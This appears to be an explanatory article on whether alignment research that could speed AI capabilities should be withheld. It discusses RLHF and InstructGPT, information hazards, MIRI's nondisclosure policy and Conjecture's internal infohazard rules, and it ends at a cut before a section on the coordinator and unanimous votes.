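# Withholding Alignment Research That Could Advance AI Capabilities

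## What is withheld, and why safety research can make AI more capable

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and how to check whether they do. Some of it also shows how to build more capable systems. People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe therefore have a reason to keep such findings private, and a few organisations have adopted policies of doing so. Their critics reply that alignment researchers elsewhere need the same findings, and that hiding results will slow progress on alignment.

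### One method, two effects

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with InstructGPT as the default language model on its API, which outside developers use to access its models. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, and it tended to treat a request as text to continue. If a user asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might bring up theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment work at OpenAI, gave that example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

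The change came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

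The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The InstructGPT training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was at that point a better use of money than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

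RLHF added little to GPT-3's raw ability, but it made the model's existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out with prompts. That makes the model more useful and easier to sell, which may matter just as much as raw ability to someone worried about the speed of AI development. On several academic tests, the training even lowered the model's scores, and the team had to mix some of the original training data back in to recover most of the loss.

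### Capability side effects

Anthropic, an AI company that sells its own models and also does alignment research, defines capabilities research in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) as work aimed at making AI systems "generally better at any sort of task". So a capability side effect is a general improvement in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call the same thing "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and explain how they arise. A researcher trying to improve a safety metric can raise that metric alone, or can build a model that is better at nearly everything, including whatever the metric measures. For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by being better calibrated (confident only when it is likely to be right) or by being more honest about what it knows. Knowing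 more facts is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They have a similar worry about training on user preferences, since users prefer smarter models.

They advise measuring both the safety metric and a standard indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike those the model was built for. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. Yet some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy, so a safety gain need not bring a capability gain, and the size of this side effect varies from project to project.

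However, the test only detects a gain in the model under study and misses ideas that somebody else later uses to build a better model. Researchers can only estimate that kind of effect, and some do so in their papers. *The Expertise Problem*, a 2022 paper on learning from human feedback, includes a questionnaire about the balance between safety and capabilities, where it concedes that better reward models "may lead to further capabilities gains" and so hasten the risks from advanced AI.

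People also disagree about how hard safety researchers should try to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika want them to avoid it where they can, because plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities. They do not consider capabilities bad in themselves, since a more capable model may avoid some failures, though it may also do more damage. Anthropic is less strict. It separates "alignment capabilities", meaning new training methods such as RLHF, from "alignment science", which checks whether those methods work and includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges a long argument over whether RLHF "really" was safety research. It says that it was, because later safety methods depended on it and because a safety technique that also makes models more valuable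 gives developers a reason to invest in safety. Anthropic sells models, so it has a stake in that answer. But if it is right about the later methods, a rule against side effects would have deprived the field of one of its main tools.

### Information hazards

The general concept behind withholding is the information hazard, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition covers true information, someone can call an alignment result an information hazard and still think the research is excellent. The harm in this case would be faster AI development.

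Bostrom separates several ways in which information can carry risk, and three of them fit the InstructGPT case rather well:

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as a blueprint. Here that would be the contractors' rankings and the exact settings of the training run.
- An *idea hazard* lies in the general idea, even without the details. Here it is the idea that human rankings can do more for a model's usefulness than a hundredfold increase in size.
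- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already public. Researchers had published RLHF in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, so one could argue that the 2022 result mostly told people where to look.

Bostrom catalogues the harms information can cause without weighing them against its benefits, and he does not offer the concept of an information hazard as an argument for secrecy. He writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

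### Four reasons to hold a result back

In the dispute over alignment research, the reason for withholding work is that it could speed up AI development. This corresponds to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, where progress in a field causes harm no matter who makes it. A cautious researcher has in mind a competent engineer at a leading AI company who, without needing any bad intentions, reads the paper, sees that the method works and uses it.

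Misuse by bad actors is a different worry, closer to Bostrom's "enemy hazard". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The InstructGPT work also bears on misuse, because the model produced toxic text far more effectively than GPT-3 when testers explicitly told it to.

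Another reason to withhold research is commercial advantage. A firm that publishes a better training method gives it to its competitors, a loss that Bostrom lists as an "intellectual property hazard". Some people also want to keep certain text out of future models' training data, because the more test material is public, the harder it is to show that a model did not train on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes this point about safety tests.

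A decision to withhold research can rest on several of these reasons at once. If a company finds a cheap way to make its models follow instructions more reliably, its safety staff may fear that publishing the method would speed up the whole industry, while its managers may simply not want to help a rival. If the company doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell from that alone which motive decided the matter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for the field that handles information hazards and commercial confidentiality together in a four-level "disclosure ladder", and includes a procedure for judging claims that a result is an information hazard. Such a procedure has some use because a company looks better if it says it is withholding a result for safety than if it says it is doing so for profit.

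### What "not publishing" can mean

Researchers can withhold work to different degrees. In the most extreme case, a researcher never writes the result down, or drops the line of work before there is a result. More commonly, a team writes up the result and shares it only among its own members, or sometimes also with specific outsiders whose judgment it trusts.

Another option is to delay publication. This is well tested in software security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, so that the maker can ship a repair before attackers learn of the problem. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes this as a temporary information advantage for the defender, and argues that AI agents are now eroding it because they can find the same flaw independently and cheaply. The comparison with alignment research is limited. If a finding speeds up AI development, there is no patch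 to install, so the delay is only as useful as the safety work people do in the meantime. But another group can also rediscover a withheld alignment result independently, which ends the delay whether or not anyone has used the time.

Researchers can also publish a finding but leave out the sensitive parts, such as the method. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on testing models that outperform people, states, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on modelling AI risks favoured sharing high-level insights widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies.

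Partial publication works best when the danger comes from the details of a method. Leaving them out may achieve little if the idea itself is dangerous. Bostrom observes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it. If OpenAI had announced only that people preferred its small model to one a hundred times larger, and that human rankings had made the difference, a capable competitor would have known what to try next.

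An organisation that keeps a result private can still release it later, but publication can't be undone. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at humanity's long-term future, makes this point in its notes on information hazards. This is a reason to wait when the risk is unclear, though waiting also has drawbacks, which grow with time if other people could have built on the result.

### The trade-off

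Publication helps both alignment researchers and capability researchers, who often work at the same companies. With a method like RLHF, the same person may be doing both jobs. Showing that a paper would help capabilities, or that it would help safety, is therefore little reason by itself to withhold or publish it. The decision should depend on which group gains more and how soon each would have had the result anyway.

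One of the texts that Nonlinear summarises puts the first half of this into a formula for public statements about catastrophic risks:

V = ΔI − ΔIH

Here V is the value of making the statement, ΔI is the increase in humanity's chance of survival because people are better prepared, and ΔIH is the increase in the chance of catastrophe because bad actors have learned something. One can apply this to alignment research by replacing the bad actors with capability researchers and the preparation with progress on alignment.

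How much publishing a result helps safety, and how much it advances capabilities, both depend on when each group would have found the result anyway. Suppose that engineers at a large AI company would find a result within three months, while alignment researchers at universities, who have no large models to experiment on, would need two years. Publishing brings the company's work forward by three months and the universities' work forward by two years, so it seems worthwhile. Now suppose instead that the alignment researchers are about to find the result themselves and the company would not find it for two years. Publishing the same paper would then bring the company's work forward by two years and barely help the alignment researchers, so it would not be worthwhile.

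Some readers can do more with a result than others, so the number of months gained is not the only consideration. Nonlinear's notes include a framework for weighing whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) addresses the same question. The framework covers whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can absorb and apply it, and whether there is a workable defence that people could put in place. By that standard, a three-month gain for a company with enormous computing resources might outweigh a much longer gain for a small academic group, though it might not if the company's own safety team would adopt the academic result.

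Researchers who face this decision do not know these quantities. They guess how close other groups are and what those groups would do with the result, and they usually can't ask, because asking gives part of it away. What researchers do when nobody is confident of the answer therefore matters a good deal, and the main positions differ on it. *Private by default* means that results stay inside the organisation unless someone decides to release them; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, calls its version "nondisclosed-by-default". *Public by default* means that researchers publish their results unless they have a specific reason to hold one back. *Selective release*, also called differential publishing, means giving a result to a chosen audience and widening that audience only if the risk looks low.

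## The case for keeping alignment research private by default

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. It had previously published papers on the theory of reasoning and decision-making, most of which had no practical use for building AI systems. Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update*. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online, free to read, before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous work.

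### Deconfusion

Soares called MIRI's kind of research "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides (you seem to get 8 = 0). The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. A student today has no such trouble because they can learn the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

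Soares thought AI researchers were still in the position of the mathematicians of 1700 when they talked about "optimization" or "aiming" an AI system at a task. This worried him because people can build things without understanding them. Evolution produced human brains by blind search, and humans went on to use birth control rather than spread their genes as widely as possible. Developers might in a similar way reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, and then find that it pursues goals they never chose.

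MIRI therefore wanted the concepts first, and in 2017 it had started looking for a new foundation for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. It hoped for systems that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares gave no technical details, but he admitted that most outsiders would see only academic interest in this work and that the new algorithms would not be sorting images anytime soon.

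### Reasons that do not depend on danger

Some of Soares's reasons for privacy would hold even if the research posed no risk. One is that half-formed ideas help few outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded what he knew about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists were better off waiting for the equations, and Soares thought MIRI's own work was still at the stage of Faraday's notes. He pointed to logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Engineers had no use for it, and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI cared about such things, so Soares concluded that they gained little from the papers.

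This explains why MIRI might not bother to publish, but it is a weak reason for a rule against publishing. It also leaves out the few outsiders who were trying to resolve the same confusions. Soares acknowledged that making collaboration with them harder was a real cost of the policy. To reduce it, he invited them to get in touch or join MIRI.

Soares also argued that explaining research takes time. MIRI believed it was working against a deadline, and every week a researcher spent explaining or defending an intuition to strangers was a week without new research. Even imagining an audience takes up attention, which is why some start-up founders like to work in secret at first. Soares did not consider this distraction a major reason for privacy on its own.

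### Ideas that researchers avoid

A more unusual reason is psychological. Soares reported that people at MIRI, including himself, flinched away from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not yet thought through. Thinking it through takes a lot of work, so they usually hadn't done it, and they avoided a large area that might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for. If every idea must be safe to share with everyone, researchers will drop ideas that are only probably safe.

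MIRI had tried closed retreats where everyone knew that discussions would stay private, and researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. The new policy was meant to bring the same freedom to everyday work. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues immediately and would have to ask whether it was dangerous only if they wanted to share it outside MIRI.

The evidence for this is the researchers' own testimony, and they were unusually anxious about their ideas. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was harmless before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. A less anxious research group would presumably gain less from a promise of privacy.

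### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The remaining reason is the information hazard. Soares claimed that nobody could tell beforehand whether MIRI's research would speed up AI development, and he used two comparisons from mathematics to show how differently things might turn out.

Interval arithmetic is the harmless case. A computer stores most numbers only approximately, and the small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If x lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, the square root operation returns the bounds 1.974 and 2.025, and the true square root lies between them. The user then knows how large the error can be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make the calculation faster, so discovering it would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If alignment theory turned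 out like this, Soares wanted MIRI to spread it as widely as possible, so that the people building AI would adopt it.

Probability theory is a worrying precedent for publishing alignment research. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to reason about their algorithms, even though it isn't enough by itself to distinguish cats from dogs and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. The mathematicians who first worked out the odds in games of chance could hardly have foreseen this use. A good theory of alignable optimization might likewise lead to new ways of building powerful AI, perhaps many years later, and it would then be much less clear that MIRI should have published it.

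Soares called for caution and for delays that might be very long, since it can take a long time to find out where an insight leads. But it's hard to see what would ever end such a delay. He describes insights close to alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and no one can prove that a basic idea will never have a harmful use. If nobody can foresee which insight will unlock a capability, the benefits of sharing are also uncertain, because a withheld insight might have been what an alignment researcher elsewhere was missing.

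Soares conceded that the danger is smaller if AGI is close. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is already close to producing AGI, a new theory of optimization has no time to change how people build AI. MIRI's work would then matter mainly where it applied directly to deep learning systems. But people at MIRI disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

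The concession matters more now than it did in 2018. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. That leaves little time for research to follow a path as slow as the one from probability theory to image classifiers. And if an alignment result is valuable mainly because it applies to existing networks, the people who train those networks need to know about it.

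### The expected costs

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, because fewer people would get to try out working with it.
- Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from MIRI's insights as they came up.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists at other institutions.
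- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort, both socially and in administration.

He planned to make up for some of the recruitment losses, and MIRI's workshops, internships and summer programme could help. He was not very worried about researchers elsewhere, since he thought they had little use for half-formed ideas. MIRI would probably face the other three drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

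Even after counting all this, Soares expected "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". This is a bolder claim than the usual argument for secrecy, which is that safety justifies slower research. It can also be checked, at least roughly, against later events.

### What came of the private research

By the end of 2019 MIRI was describing its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later Malo Bourgon (2020), MIRI's chief operating officer, reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that progress had been limited. He included a statement from Soares, who wrote that the project of finding new foundations had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back.

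Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He wrote that part of the reason for giving up was that the work seemed to be moving too slowly for the time available. This raises doubts about the policy, which MIRI had adopted partly to move faster.

It doesn't refute the forecast, though. Soares had predicted that MIRI would move faster in private than in public, and nobody knows how the same people would have done in public. He had called the work "blue sky" research from the beginning, and such research often fails. Neither he nor Bourgon blamed the secrecy, but it could have played a part in two of the three explanations Soares considered. Outside readers might have spotted a flaw in the theory earlier, and visiting scientists might have noticed mistakes in how MIRI was doing the research. Soares had expected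 to lose this kind of feedback.

A small piece of evidence also favours seclusion. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside, and Bourgon reported that research there felt faster, with quicker feedback and more changes of direction. The biggest change was abandoning the 2017 project. But a group could live and work this way and still publish all its results.

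The policy always allowed exceptions. In 2020 MIRI published Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling an agent and its surroundings. It also published infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis considered. Most of the other research stayed private, and Bourgon warned that the public part was not representative of the whole. MIRI still does not appear to have released the results of the 2017 project, so another group could try the same alternative to gradient descent and run into the same obstacle. Outsiders also can't check whether the secrecy protected anyone, because they can't see whether the project produced anything that would have helped capabilities.

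MIRI did mainly technical research from 2000 until about 2022, then turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Some technical work continued after 2022. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes a small team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022.

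Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, has since described a big research push that was "absolutely the right bet" but produced "(essentially) nothing". He seems to mean the same effort MIRI has described, though he dates it to 2020 and 2021, somewhat later than MIRI does. He calls the older work on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, a clear success because its ideas have become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. MIRI published much of that work, and its ideas could hardly have spread otherwise. But the private project was also more speculative, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the secrecy mattered.

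The predicted trouble with donors was slow to appear. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2024) explained that it had run no formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research ambitions. Its next public appeal, in late 2025, raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. By then it was asking for money to warn people about AI, so the shortfall is weak evidence about donors' willingness to fund private research. A few large donors may have known MIRI well enough to fund work they could not see, and a less established group could not count on that.

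### Leake's argument

Soares thought that some alignment results would be harmless but hard to recognise as such. Tamsin Leake (2024) takes a harder line in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, arguing that almost no idea about AI helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, published the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work.

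She starts from the view that alignment is a race. It doesn't matter how fast alignment researchers make progress, only whether they finish before someone builds a superintelligence without them. So before publishing, a researcher should ask whether the result helps alignment *more* than it helps capabilities, and Leake gives several reasons to expect that it won't:

- Far more people work on capabilities, and they have far more money and computing power to use on whatever they read.
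- An alignment method is easy to get slightly wrong, and a slightly wrong version may still be a good recipe for a powerful AI system.
- Methods that make AI more understandable or more helpful will help whoever uses them, and most users are not trying to solve alignment.
- People who focus on alignment may be better at working out what they need for themselves, in which case they gain less from reading other people's ideas.

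She also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public. People pay attention to only a fraction of what is available, so drawing attention to a known idea can still do harm (Bostrom's attention hazard). Nor does she excuse a single post because its effect is tiny, since it is still a push in the wrong direction. She concedes that alignment researchers will find it harder to succeed if they can't talk in public, but thinks this is better than the present situation. She says that no infrastructure exists for sharing work privately, and that people should keep their work to themselves or, if they find that too difficult, stop thinking about AI and do something else.

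That last piece of advice brings back a problem that Soares had already described. He wanted privacy so that researchers would stop flinching from their own ideas. If this worked, it was because they had colleagues to tell. A lone researcher who follows Leake's rule has nobody to tell and will start flinching again. Several people made a similar point in reply to her. One wrote that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking in "conditions of paranoid secrecy". Another, leogao, said that fear of discussing capabilities had already harmed the debate about alignment, and that being afraid even to think about them does more damage.

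Leake and Soares also differ over which research is dangerous. A list in the replies, apparently Leake's own, names corrigibility (roughly, getting an AI system to accept correction), decision theory and embedded agency as topics that are usually good to publish, because they mostly concern what to aim an AI at rather than how to aim it. MIRI had worked on similar subjects for years, and Soares was worried about exactly this kind of deep theory, because it might turn out like probability theory. Leake worries more about interpretability and other work on existing systems. Another commenter thought that embedded agency could be harmful too. A rule to keep only dangerous results private is hard to apply when people who favour withholding disagree about which results are dangerous, which may be why Leake and Soares both prefer to keep research private by default.

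The best reply to Leake uses her own premise that alignment researchers are heavily outnumbered. A commenter named Ryan put the ratio at more than ten to one. If people on both sides are equally able, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to working on them full time, and accidental side effects of their safety work should add less than that. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own field might slow down by half.

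Suppose, with invented numbers, that under open publication AGI is 10 years away and alignment is 12, so alignment arrives two years too late. On Ryan's assumptions, withholding all safety research delays AGI to 11 years at most. If it also halves the speed of alignment research, alignment takes 24 years and arrives 13 years too late. Withholding would help only if alignment took less than 13 years, so secrecy could slow the research by no more than about 8%. Soares would have accepted that condition, because he expected secrecy to speed up his research. Leake can't easily accept it, because she grants that secrecy makes alignment harder.

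She could still deny that an alignment researcher's side effects are so small. Someone replying to Ryan brought up RLHF, the training method that made GPT-3 much easier for customers to use. One such method may matter more than the work of hundreds of capability researchers, and comparing the number of researchers would not account for that. Ryan doubted the example but agreed that the conclusion would change if safety research produced advances that were both hard to replace and more useful for capabilities than direct capabilities work.

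In the longest reply, LawrenceC wrote that he knew of very few capability insights, if any, that had come out of alignment research. He thought the real disagreement was over whether most alignment research helps with alignment, and suspected that Leake did not believe it does. If she is right, people should stop doing the research, whether or not they publish it. Otherwise, he saw little reason to expect research aimed at alignment to help mostly with capabilities.

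### When both goals need the same understanding

An answer to LawrenceC's last point came up in a 2023 debate among alignment researchers about whether to publish work on mechanistic interpretability. A contributor using the name Lucius argued that anyone who understands a network well enough to align it will also understand it well enough to improve it. He thinks researchers will probably need to understand language models so well that they could write one by hand in an ordinary programming language, without any training, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Developers arrived at today's designs largely by guesswork, so he expects those designs to be far from the best possible. Someone who understood models that well would probably see how to build much better ones.

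Interpretability has hardly advanced capabilities so far, but on this view that proves little, because interpretability doesn't yet explain much. It has done little for alignment for the same reason. A comment in the debate compared this to physics, where quantum mechanics does not divide into one part for building reactors and another for building bombs. Leake's argument depends on who reads a paper and what resources they have, but this argument would apply even if the two sides were the same size.

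The best reply is that both sides use the same understanding, but alignment researchers need it more. Capability researchers can change something, train the model and see whether its score improves, without knowing why. The researchers who organised the debate observed that most advances had come from this sort of trial and error and some broad insights, and very few from understanding particular networks in detail. Alignment researchers usually have no such score. As LawrenceC pointed out in his reply to Leake, it is much harder to find out whether a theory of how AI systems might deceive their developers is even sensible. So a better understanding of networks may be just one of several ways to advance capabilities, while alignment may be impossible without it. Even Soares's remarks about evolution support this reply, since he used them to show that people could reach AGI without understanding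 what they were doing, but could not safely control it that way.

This reply depends on trial and error continuing to work. If it slows down, or if interpretability becomes as good as Lucius hopes, capability researchers will have more use for the understanding than they do now. The organisers acknowledged that interpretability might have contributed so little only because it was too far behind the most advanced models to be useful.

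Lucius therefore wanted the field to prepare for success. He pointed out that researchers at different organisations had no good way to discuss sensitive results, and he suggested confidentiality agreements, some based only on a promise. Soares, in the same debate, favoured a closed research community, which would be a form of selective release. Lucius thought such arrangements should be in place before anyone had a result that needed them, because setting them up later could use up time when it was scarcest.

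## How a secrecy policy works inside an organisation: Conjecture

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, had put arrangements of this kind in writing a year earlier. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the rules word for word, except for details of its computer security ("infohazard" is short for "information hazard"). MIRI had explained why it wanted privacy, but Conjecture also set out who may tell what to whom and who can change those permissions. It published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them, organisations with similar rules could speak more freely with each other, and readers could suggest improvements.

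### Why people from an open-source group chose secrecy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in early 2022. The founders and early staff were mostly former members of EleutherAI, according to the company's profile on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. EleutherAI was a loose collective of volunteers who built large language models and gave them away. Leahy and Black had helped start it in 2020 to recreate GPT-3.

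Despite this background, Conjecture chose secrecy because it expected its alignment work to turn up ways of making AI more capable. It also thought that AGI was not many years away and that other companies were racing towards it. Like Soares, it thought that people usually can't tell beforehand which findings are dangerous, and an open collective has no good way to control who learns of them. Conjecture wrote that alignment needed coordinated organisations whose management could be trusted with information and resources, and that this was a major reason for starting a company instead of giving EleutherAI more computing power.

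Conjecture was a venture-backed, for-profit company, so it also had a commercial reason to keep faster training methods secret. The policy covered only direct hazards concerning AGI capabilities and excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation.

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. It wrote that sharing information makes alignment researchers more effective and that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", which is useful only if people share it.

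### The levels and the hazards

Every project at Conjecture was to have one of three levels:

- *Secret*: only specific people may know, and a written list names each of them. The list can include people outside the company.
- *Private*: only certain groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and one other alignment organisation.
- *Public*: anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion about what they promote.

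Conjecture's "private" level is looser than its name suggests, and Conjecture advised staff to use it sparingly because who belongs to a group is unclear.

The policy gives five examples of information to treat as hazardous. The first three are code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two apply Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard. Staff should not reveal that Conjecture uses a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in using one.

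The levels apply mostly to whole projects and their code, because single ideas are hard to track and one secret is easier to keep than a hundred. Conjecture accepted the drawback that a project's harmless findings are kept secret along with the dangerous one.

Staff at Conjecture were also to keep secrets from each other. The rule was "need to know", so a researcher could talk freely only to the people on her project's list. Ideally, people outside a secret project would not even know how many such projects existed. At MIRI, by contrast, Soares hoped that privacy towards the outside world would let colleagues talk freely among themselves.

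### One project from first idea to release

Suppose that a researcher on a public interpretability project notices that one component of a language model does almost nothing early in training. She suspects that leaving it out at first would make training cheaper. (The project is invented, but the steps come from the policy and the advice Conjecture attached to it.)

*She decides whether to raise it.* Conjecture advised staff in this position to assume the idea was hazardous and to speak privately with the project's leader or the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy. She should do this aloud if possible, because writing leaves traces. If she thought the idea was useful for alignment and very unlikely to improve capabilities, she could discuss it normally. The rules are a little unclear here, because they also make any new project secret by default if it could "conceivably" advance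 capabilities. Almost any study of how networks work could conceivably do that, so a lot depends on her judgment.

*Leahy and the project leader set the secrecy level.* They review what the project covers, what people have already written down about it, who knows and who ought to know. Anyone may ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy has to agree unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept at once. In this case, they split the idea off into a secret project to find out how dangerous it is without closing the original one. They list everyone who knows in an access document and move the existing notes and code to a folder that only those people can open.

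*The team decides whom to add.* The researcher needs an engineer to run the experiments. She talks to the project leader, then tells all current members and gives them a chance to object. Leahy decides if anyone objects. He can also veto the engineer when nobody does, but he is supposed to do this only if he knows something about the person that the others don't.

Suppose a researcher from another organisation asks a Conjecture employee at a conference what she is working on. She can describe her public projects and say that there are others she doesn't discuss. If someone mentions an idea very close to hers, she can listen but can't share what she knows without permission. Conjecture said that getting permission was intentionally slow.

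*The team releases one fact.* The experiments also produce a harmless observation that would help colleagues on other projects. Everyone who knows the secret has to agree in writing before anyone shares the observation. It then counts as private, while the rest stays secret.

*The team and Leahy move the project from secret to private.* Every member has to agree, and so does Leahy.

*The team and outside reviewers make it public.* Every member again has to agree, and the team also has to consult trusted people outside the company and get approval from "a strong majority" of them. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, well-known alignment researchers who had all commented on the draft policy, but none had confirmed yet. The reviewers would have to learn the finding to judge it, so even asking for permission to publish would reveal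 it to more people.

At Conjecture, any one person can normally have a new project made secret by asking, but publishing it requires everyone involved to consent on two separate occasions. The stricter rule for publishing makes sense because publication can't be undone, and Conjecture told staff to avoid trying to withdraw what was already public.

If the researcher accidentally let something slip, she was supposed to tell the project leader and Leahy as soon as possible, before going back to the people who heard it, and they would decide together what to do. Conjecture promised leniency for mistakes, especially in the first few months. The penalty for a deliberate leak was immediate dismissal. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and share his reasoning with those who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would take over, possibly with outside reviewers. The company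 also asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture's reason for keeping secrets even from its own staff was that "trust does not scale". If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and one person's lapse has no bearing on anyone else's, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the same formula gives those for five:

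| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if it shared them with the whole company. The lower two rows of the table support this conclusion, but the top row does not, because 30 people who are each 99% reliable would keep the secret more often than not.

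The formula assumes that lapses are independent, which they wouldn't be in a small company, because colleagues share managers and habits and go through the same crises. A bitter dispute, for example, could make several of them careless at once. If lapses cluster like this, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than in the table. In the extreme case, where either everyone keeps the secret or everyone leaks it, 30 people who are each 90% reliable keep it 90% of the time instead of 4%. At 99% reliability, the formula can't underestimate the chance of a leak by much, because 30 risks of 1% can't add up to more than 30%.

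Reliability also falls with time. As Conjecture pointed out, a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret in any given year, independently of other years and people, the chance that five people all keep it for ten years is only about 60%.

Each person's reliability may also depend on the size of the circle. Someone who can talk to 29 colleagues has less reason to confide in a friend than someone who can talk to four. If cutting the circle from 30 people to five lowered each person's reliability from 99% to about 94%, the chance of keeping the secret would still be 74%. The case for small circles therefore depends on how well people cope with being in one.

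The table also treats every project separately, but Leahy belonged to every circle, so a single lapse by him could expose all the secret projects.

### The coordinator and the unanimous vote

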